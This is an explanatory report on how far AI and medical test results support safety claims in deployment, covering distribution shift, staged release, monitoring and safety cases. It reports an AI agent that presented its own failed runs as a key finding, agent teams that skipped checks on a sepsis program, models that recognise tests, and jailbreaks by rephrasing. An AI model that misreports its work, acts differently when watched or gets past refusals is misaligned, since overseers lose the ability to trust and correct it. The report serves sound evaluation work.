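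To check whether test prompts represent ordinary use, Kaur compared two test suites with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, the test prompts resembled one another 3.1 to 3.5 times as much as they resembled the real queries. The suites are therefore a poor sample of ordinary use. They may still represent attacks well, which is their purpose, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to test this against.

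Kaur has no new measurements for the remaining condition and cites published attacks in which models that refuse a request comply when it is rewritten in the past tense or translated into another language. Developers need this condition because test prompts are not a random sample of real use, public prompts can end up in training data, and attackers rephrase a request after a refusal. A random sample of real use would include rephrased and translated requests in the right proportions, so developers could estimate the average harm rate from it without this condition.

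### A context that the tests almost never contain

Suppose a model always responds harmfully in one context and never does otherwise. If this context makes up 1 in 100,000 test inputs, the chance that 10,000 independent tests all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 90.5\%.$$

In use, the same context might make up 1 in 100 inputs. The harm rate would then be 1%, or 10,000 harmful responses in every million.

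A gap between the inputs in a test and those in use can arise without anyone intending it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. Another example is a language model whose tests contain few toxic messages, although some of its users write little else.

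After 10,000 clean tests, the developers can be 95% confident that the harm rate on test inputs is at most 0.03%. This alone puts no limit on the harm rate in use. But as with hospital B, if the density ratio is at most $M$ and the standard of harm is the same, the harm rate in use is at most $M$ times the rate in the tests.

| Limit on the density ratio, $M$ | Highest harm rate in use after 10,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to guarantee at most 1% in use |
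|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 299 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 2,995 |
| 100 | 3% | 29,956 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 299,572 |
| 10,000 | No useful limit | About 3 million |

In the example, the ratio is 1,000, so the developers could guarantee only that the harm rate in use is at most 30%. Someone has to justify $M$ from knowledge of the users and of how the test writers chose their prompts, because the test results cannot determine it.

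### Limits for testers who see only inputs and outputs

A better analysis of the same test results would not help. Srivastava proves this with a version of the earlier argument about two possible worlds, comparing the model in the example with a safe model that responds identically except in the rare context.

1. With a probability of 90.5%, none of the 10,000 tests contains the context. The results then look the same for both models, so the testers give the same estimate of the harm rate in use.
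2. The true rates are 0% and 1%. The distances from any estimate to these two values sum to at least 1 percentage point, so they average at least half a point.
3. The testers' expected error, averaged over the two models, is therefore at least $0.905 \times 0.5 \approx 0.45$ points. For at least one of the models, it is that large or larger.

A tester who ran no tests and always answered "0.5%" would be off by half a percentage point for either model, so the 10,000 tests have hardly helped.

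In general, let the context make up a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and $\delta$ of inputs in use, and let $L$ be the difference between the two models' harm rates within it. With $m$ random tests, the expected error for one of the models is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{2}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Srivastava states this with a 4 in place of the 2, which is also correct but weaker. A limit on the density ratio restores a guarantee because it keeps $\delta$ at or below $M\varepsilon$. A context that is common in use then cannot be too rare in the tests, so enough tests will find it.

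Testers can also choose each prompt based on earlier responses. Srivastava's bound for such testers is much weaker, about 0.0002 percentage points with the same $\varepsilon$ and number of tests, because in its worst case the context's average frequency in use is at most $\varepsilon$. Proving a large error for these testers requires an additional assumption from cryptography. The theorems therefore don't rule out that a skilled search could succeed. Like the earlier impossibility theorems, they also don't establish how often real models have such contexts.

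### Test results that carried over unevenly

Some recent comparisons show how much results can differ between settings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score each model by the share of the requirements for an employee's work that its output meets. Epoch could hand over a task only if the model scored 100%.

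In October 2026 the leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both scored 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested their successors and four other models. None met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. The index can also hide differences between kinds of task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

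These tests measure ability rather than safety, but they require the same inference from test results to behaviour in use. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for these benchmarks. Real work also requires judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

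Developers often test the safety of a single agent, while customers deploy a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

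With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four. A developer who had measured the gap on one task could not have predicted it on the other.

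Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it if they noticed. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The adjustment may overstate the behaviours' role, because the AI model that searched the transcripts for them knew how each program had performed. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

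The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This brought the teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and did so for most models on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The study covers only Anthropic's models, so developers of other models would have to test their own teams.

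Tests can also differ from real use because they are recognisable as tests. If a model responds differently when an input looks like a test, even a large set of test prompts may rarely show how it responds to realistic inputs. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal signals separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. But a model that recognises a test may not behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same. Developers can compare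 how often a model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real traffic. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the two rates were similar except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. This comparison can reveal unrealistic tests, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### What additional evidence assumes

Developers can go beyond a single list of prompts by testing more broadly, releasing the model in stages and examining its internals. Each method adds evidence, but it also adds an assumption.

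Broad testing lowers the density ratio. If developers suspect that a context is dangerous and give it 1% of their 10,000 tests, they will see it about 100 times. This assumes that they have thought of every context that matters, or at least that none is much more common in use than in the tests.

Skilled testers can also search for failures, and Kaur calculates how much an unsuccessful search lowers the odds that a model is unsafe. Suppose a search would elicit harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds fall by a factor of nine. Developers using a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a harmful response, to get the same effect if an unsafe model's harm rate were 0.1% and an acceptable one's 0.05%. But if the search also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The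 developers can estimate the 90% by trying the search on a model they know is unsafe, but they then have to assume that the new model, if unsafe, would be as easy to expose.

Staged release replaces test prompts with real use. If the first 10,000 conversations are a random sample of later ones, a context that makes up 1% of use will almost certainly appear, and the single-hospital formula applies. This assumes that later users will resemble the early ones. If the early users are all business customers, and the context occurs in 1 in 100,000 of their conversations, the chance of missing it is again 90%. The developers must also be able to recognise harm when it happens, and some people will already have been harmed by then.

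Developers with access to a model's internals can estimate how common a dangerous context is in use with the help of a probe, a simple classifier trained to flag the context from the model's internal signals. Suppose the probe flags 90% of inputs in the dangerous context and 5% of all others. If it flags 5.85% of inputs in use, the earlier correction for label shift implies that the context makes up $(5.85 - 5)/(90 - 5) = 1\%$ of them. This estimate assumes that the probe is as accurate in use as in the tests, and it is sensitive to small changes in that accuracy. If the false alarm rate in use were 5.85% instead of 5%, flagging 5.85% of inputs would be consistent with the context never occurring.

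Srivastava also states how many samples would be enough to estimate the whole harm rate with such a probe, but the proof uses an incorrect formula for the harm rate within the context. For a probe that misses half the dangerous inputs and never raises a false alarm, the formula gives twice the true rate. Developers should therefore not base a safety claim on that sample size. If they can collect a random sample of real conversations and judge the responses, they can estimate the harm rate without a probe.

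## Writing a safety claim for a deployed system

Suppose the developers of the pneumonia classifier advertise it as "validated as 95% accurate and safe for clinical use". The 95% comes from hospital A, where the classifier was wrong on 100 of 2,000 test patients. A doctor at hospital B would probably take the figure as a promise about B's patients. The developers can follow six steps to replace the advertised claim with one that their data support.

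1. Name the target domains: the hospital, patients, equipment, software version and period. Staff or software must be able to check each condition. An image file records the patient's age and the scanner model, but nobody can check whether a patient is "similar to the training data".
2. State the relatedness assumption. Even a claim based on B's own patients needs one, because later patients may differ from those in the sample.
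3. Cite the evidence for the assumption and name the people who judged it. Radiographers can confirm that the scanners are the same, and radiologists that the definition of pneumonia is.
4. Give the resulting bound and its confidence level, with separate limits for missed cases and false alarms.
5. Say what happens outside the named domains, for example who reads a child's X-ray.
6. Set the observation that would withdraw the claim. Choosing the number before release makes it harder to explain away bad results later.

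*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) also recommends starting from the claim and then working out what evidence it needs. It describes starting from whatever data are available as a recurring mistake.

The bound depends on which evidence and assumption the developers use. In the last two rows below, B has confirmed the diagnoses of 300 random patients, and the classifier was wrong on 15 of them.

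| Evidence | Assumption | Highest error at B, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 patients from A | None | 100% |
| 2,000 patients from A | Total variation distance between A and B of at most 0.10 | 15.9% |
| 300 patients from B | None, but only for the period of the sample | 7.6% |
| 300 patients from B | Label shift only, with at most 20% of patients sick | 12% |

The last row also covers later months. Suppose 30 of the 300 patients had pneumonia, and the classifier missed 4 of them and raised 11 false alarms among the other 270. We can then be 95% confident that it both misses at most 31% of patients with pneumonia and raises false alarms for at most 7.2% of those without it. If 20% of patients have pneumonia, the error is at most $0.2 \times 31\% + 0.8 \times 7.2\% \approx 12\%$.

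The developers could then write:

> Version 3.2 of the classifier reads frontal chest X-rays of adults from hospital B's two fixed scanners. In a random sample of 300 such patients from June to August 2026, it missed 4 of the 30 with pneumonia and raised false alarms for 11 of the other 270. With 95% confidence, it misses at most 31% of patients with pneumonia and raises false alarms for at most 7.2% of the rest. If at most 20% of patients have pneumonia, its overall error is at most 12%. These limits apply until 31 August 2027 if the scanners, the software and B's definition of pneumonia stay the same, and if X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia look as they did in the sample. B's head of radiology has reviewed these conditions. A radiologist reads every X-ray, and the classifier only sets the order. The software gives no answer for children or for portable X-rays, and the developers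 make no claim about other hospitals. Hospital B will switch the classifier off if it is wrong on 11 or more of the 100 random patients whose diagnoses the hospital confirms each month, or if it flags more than 20% of a month's patients.

The claim no longer includes the word "safe" because safety also depends on what doctors do with the classifier's answers. A classifier that may miss as many as 31% of pneumonia cases would be a poor basis for sending people home. It may be acceptable for sorting a queue, although a patient it misses will wait longer. The 31% limit is high because the sample contained only 30 sick patients. With 150 sick patients and the same share of misses, the limit would fall to about 20%.

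The monthly rule balances false alarms against missed failures. If the true error stays at 5%, the chance of 11 or more mistakes among 100 patients is about 1% in any month and 13% over a year, so the hospital might switch off a good classifier. If the error rises to 15%, the first full month's check has a 90% chance of triggering the rule. The limit on flagged patients can be checked without diagnoses. The classifier normally flags about 12% of patients, and the hazy scanner from the earlier example would raise that to 27%. A stricter definition of pneumonia would not change the share of patients flagged, so B needs both rules.

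### Promising less than everywhere

Companies that build automated vehicles similarly restrict their claims to an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they designed the system, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A driverless taxi might operate only on mapped streets in one city when there is no snow. If snow begins during a trip, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop, because nobody on board is expected to take over. Lin and colleagues treat this domain as part of the claim, so a company needs further evidence to extend it.

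An operational design domain lists the conditions that may occur but usually not how often they occur. Suppose a car has one crash per million miles by day and four at night. Its overall rate is 1.3 if a tenth of its miles are at night and 2.5 if half are. The company can promise a rate of at most four for any mix of day and night if nothing else changes.

Lin and colleagues also explain why public driving records are a weak basis for comparing companies. California has collected reports of disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving during a test. A company that tests on harder streets may report more disengagements even if its system is better. The US road safety agency collects crash reports, but these do not include the miles driven, so readers cannot use them alone to calculate crash rates. A company with ten crashes in 10 million miles has a lower crash rate than one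 with five in 1 million, despite having more crashes.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has published a comparison with human drivers that accounts for distance, based on 7.14 million miles. That is too few miles to conclude much about deaths. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous car would have a 93% chance of driving 7.14 million miles without causing one. To be 95% confident that its rate is lower than the human one, the company would need about 300 million miles without a death.

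In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for a stated intended use. A hospital can narrow the claim further through local validation, testing the device on its own patients first, as B did with 300 patients. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed different alert thresholds at different health systems.

Software changes after release, and a test result applies only to the version tested. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for the pneumonia classifier might allow a new alert threshold at each hospital but not extending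 its use to children.

The plan could include comparing the new version's answers with the old version's, which requires no diagnoses. The new version can be wrong only where the old version was wrong or where the two give different answers. If they differ on 2% of B's patients, the limit on the overall error rises from 12% to 14%. A larger change would require a new labelled sample.

According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, but only as far as the system's intended purpose demands. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment.

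Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* reproduces a passage under which authorities should presume that a provider meets this requirement if it trained and tested the system on data from the intended setting. The presumption depends on the data, not the system's accuracy, so it could apply to a classifier trained and tested at B even if the classifier was wrong on 30% of B's patients.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. The Act sets no general number, but it requires providers to declare accuracy levels and measures in the instructions for use. Hospital B could learn very little from a declared accuracy of "95%" with no domain specified, so the instructions are a good place for the full claim.

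Neither rule applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A type of device already on the EU market by then will have to comply only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Commission may also limit these requirements for products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

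European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the official standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management. Developers therefore don't yet have an official standard for showing that their data fit the setting.

### Collecting evidence during use

A developer who cannot get enough target data before release can release the system in stages. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

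The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also restricts the pilot's domain to the services in the company's proposal, and the pilot runs for 12 months. The state does not endorse the technology, and the company's terms of service may not exclude its liability for harm. The company may share data with outside auditors for statistical validation if it removes patients' identities.

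The table shows what the reviews could establish if the physicians found no serious errors.

| Patients reviewed | Highest rate of serious errors, with 95% confidence | Chance of seeing no case of an error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The first 100 patients are enough to reveal a common problem. If 5% of prescriptions were seriously wrong, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. But even 500 patients would probably not reveal an error that affects one in 1,000. They would also provide little evidence about small groups. If 2% of patients have a condition that makes a treatment risky, about 10 of the 500 will have it. Even if all 10 prescriptions are correct, that is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% in that group.

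As in any staged release, these limits depend on later patients resembling the first ones, but people who sign up early may be younger or healthier. The limits also depend on the physician's opinion being the correct label. A physician can spot an unsuitable prescription immediately but may give an opinion before a skin reaction appears, which can take weeks.

Reviewers also miss errors. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for reviews in which the reviewer lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge independently. They propose measuring, among other things, how often reviewers detect planted errors. If a physician caught only 60% of planted errors, and real errors were equally hard to spot, 100 clean reviews would support an upper limit on the error rate of about 5% instead of 3%.

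In the last stage, the chance that the review catches a rise in serious errors depends on the size of the weekly sample. If the sample were 20 patients and the rate of serious errors rose to 5%, a week's sample would contain at least one such error 64% of the time. At a rate of 1%, it would do so only 18% of the time. A staged release should therefore set in advance how many errors would keep the review from loosening at the 100th patient, or would tighten it again.

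### Monitoring with late diagnoses

Monitoring works more slowly when the correct labels arrive late. Suppose hospital B reads 1,000 X-rays a week and takes six weeks to confirm a diagnosis. A change in the patients then raises the classifier's error from 5% to 15%, which means 100 additional wrong answers a week. If B needs four weeks to collect its monthly sample, the total before anyone sees the result is

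$$1{,}000 \times 0.10 \times (4 + 6) = 1{,}000 \text{ additional wrong answers}.$$

Taking a larger sample each week would shorten the four weeks but not the six. Faster signals can help, such as a change in the share of patients flagged, a new scanner model in the image files, or more frequent disagreement between the classifier and the radiologists, but each detects only some kinds of change.

Doctors may also order further tests only for patients whom the classifier flags. The hospital will then learn about false alarms but almost never about missed cases, so the classifier will appear to miss nobody. B's monthly check therefore uses random patients, whether or not the classifier flagged them.

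Switching a system off doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Before releasing a system, the developers should therefore estimate how many people a failure could affect by the time monitoring detects it, and the people responsible should decide whether that number is acceptable. It may be acceptable if the failure leads to an unsuitable acne cream. If a single failure could kill someone, monitoring cannot be the main safeguard, and a person should keep approving each decision before it takes effect.

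The developers can also run the classifier on real patients without showing its predictions to their doctors, and compare the predictions with the diagnoses once these arrive. This "shadow" test measures the error at B without exposing patients to it, and late diagnoses only delay the result. It can't show how doctors would respond to the predictions, for example whether they would read an X-ray less carefully after the classifier had marked it as clear.

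Kasneci and Kasneci recommend using concrete failure thresholds to decide when to withdraw a system, and naming a person responsible for its safety. Without such a person, people may ignore a rule like "11 or more of 100" when the count reaches 12 if the classifier has become convenient.

### Safety cases

The claim about hospital B is a few paragraphs long, but the reasons for believing it are much longer. Many industries set out such reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Some leading AI developers now include safety cases in their safety policies.

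Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise how AI developers and researchers have adopted safety cases. Most of the AI safety cases they discuss focus on the decision to release a finished model, and base the claim of safety on the developer having found no problems in tests. They say this would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A safety case should therefore begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system is retired.

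*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines one developer's published safety case, similarly argues that product tests alone cannot justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. It names four things these tests do not establish, each of which has a counterpart at hospital B.

| What product tests leave open | What could go wrong with the claim about B |
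|---|---|
| Control of versions | The hospital installs version 3.3, but the limits apply to version 3.2 |
| Integrity of the tests | Some of the 300 patients were also in the training data |
| Governance of the organisation | Managers ignore the rule for switching the classifier off |
| Competence and safety culture | Staff who confirm the diagnoses make mistakes and do not report them |

The 12% statistical limit assumes that none of these things happened. The 300 test results cannot confirm this, but records of software updates, an independent check of the test data and evidence that managers have acted on earlier warnings can. The criticism is therefore correct even for a simple classifier with an excellent test.

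But even a developer who follows good engineering practice and documents every decision still needs target data to know how the classifier performs on B's patients. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers can calculate the load on a wing from known physics, but nobody can yet calculate a neural network's error at a new hospital from the network's design.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are useful. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They acknowledge that a bad one can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

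One protection is to have outsiders look for flaws in the argument. *Lessons from External Review* recommends that developers tell reviewers which decision the case supports, which version and setting it covers, how long it remains valid, and which changes would invalidate it. The claim about B includes most of this information, so a reviewer could test it by asking, for example, why the developers expect X-rays of sick patients to look the same next winter.

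### Two ways to misuse the theorems

Critics of a system can't conclude that the classifier is unsafe at hospital B just because no learning method succeeds in every domain. The theorems don't show that B is one of the domains where the classifier fails.

The argument would also imply that a radiologist who trained at hospital A is unsafe at B, because she too learned from past cases and could be wrong about B's patients if those patients differed enough from A's. The theorems justify a narrower objection, that A's data alone don't guarantee anything about performance at B. Showing that the classifier is unsafe at B requires evidence from B's own patients.

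A classifier's success at 20 hospitals does not refute the theorems, though its developers may argue that it shows they are wrong or irrelevant. The theorems are consistent with a method succeeding in any number of domains, as long as it fails in some other possible one. The record is still valuable evidence about how real hospitals are related. If the 20 were random draws from a population and the classifier clearly met its error limit at all of them, the developers can be 95% confident that it would exceed the limit at no more than 14% of hospitals in that population.

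In the third step of the procedure, a developer can cite a record of measured results as evidence for a stated assumption about the next hospital. Widespread use without measured results is much weaker evidence, as Epic's first sepsis model showed.
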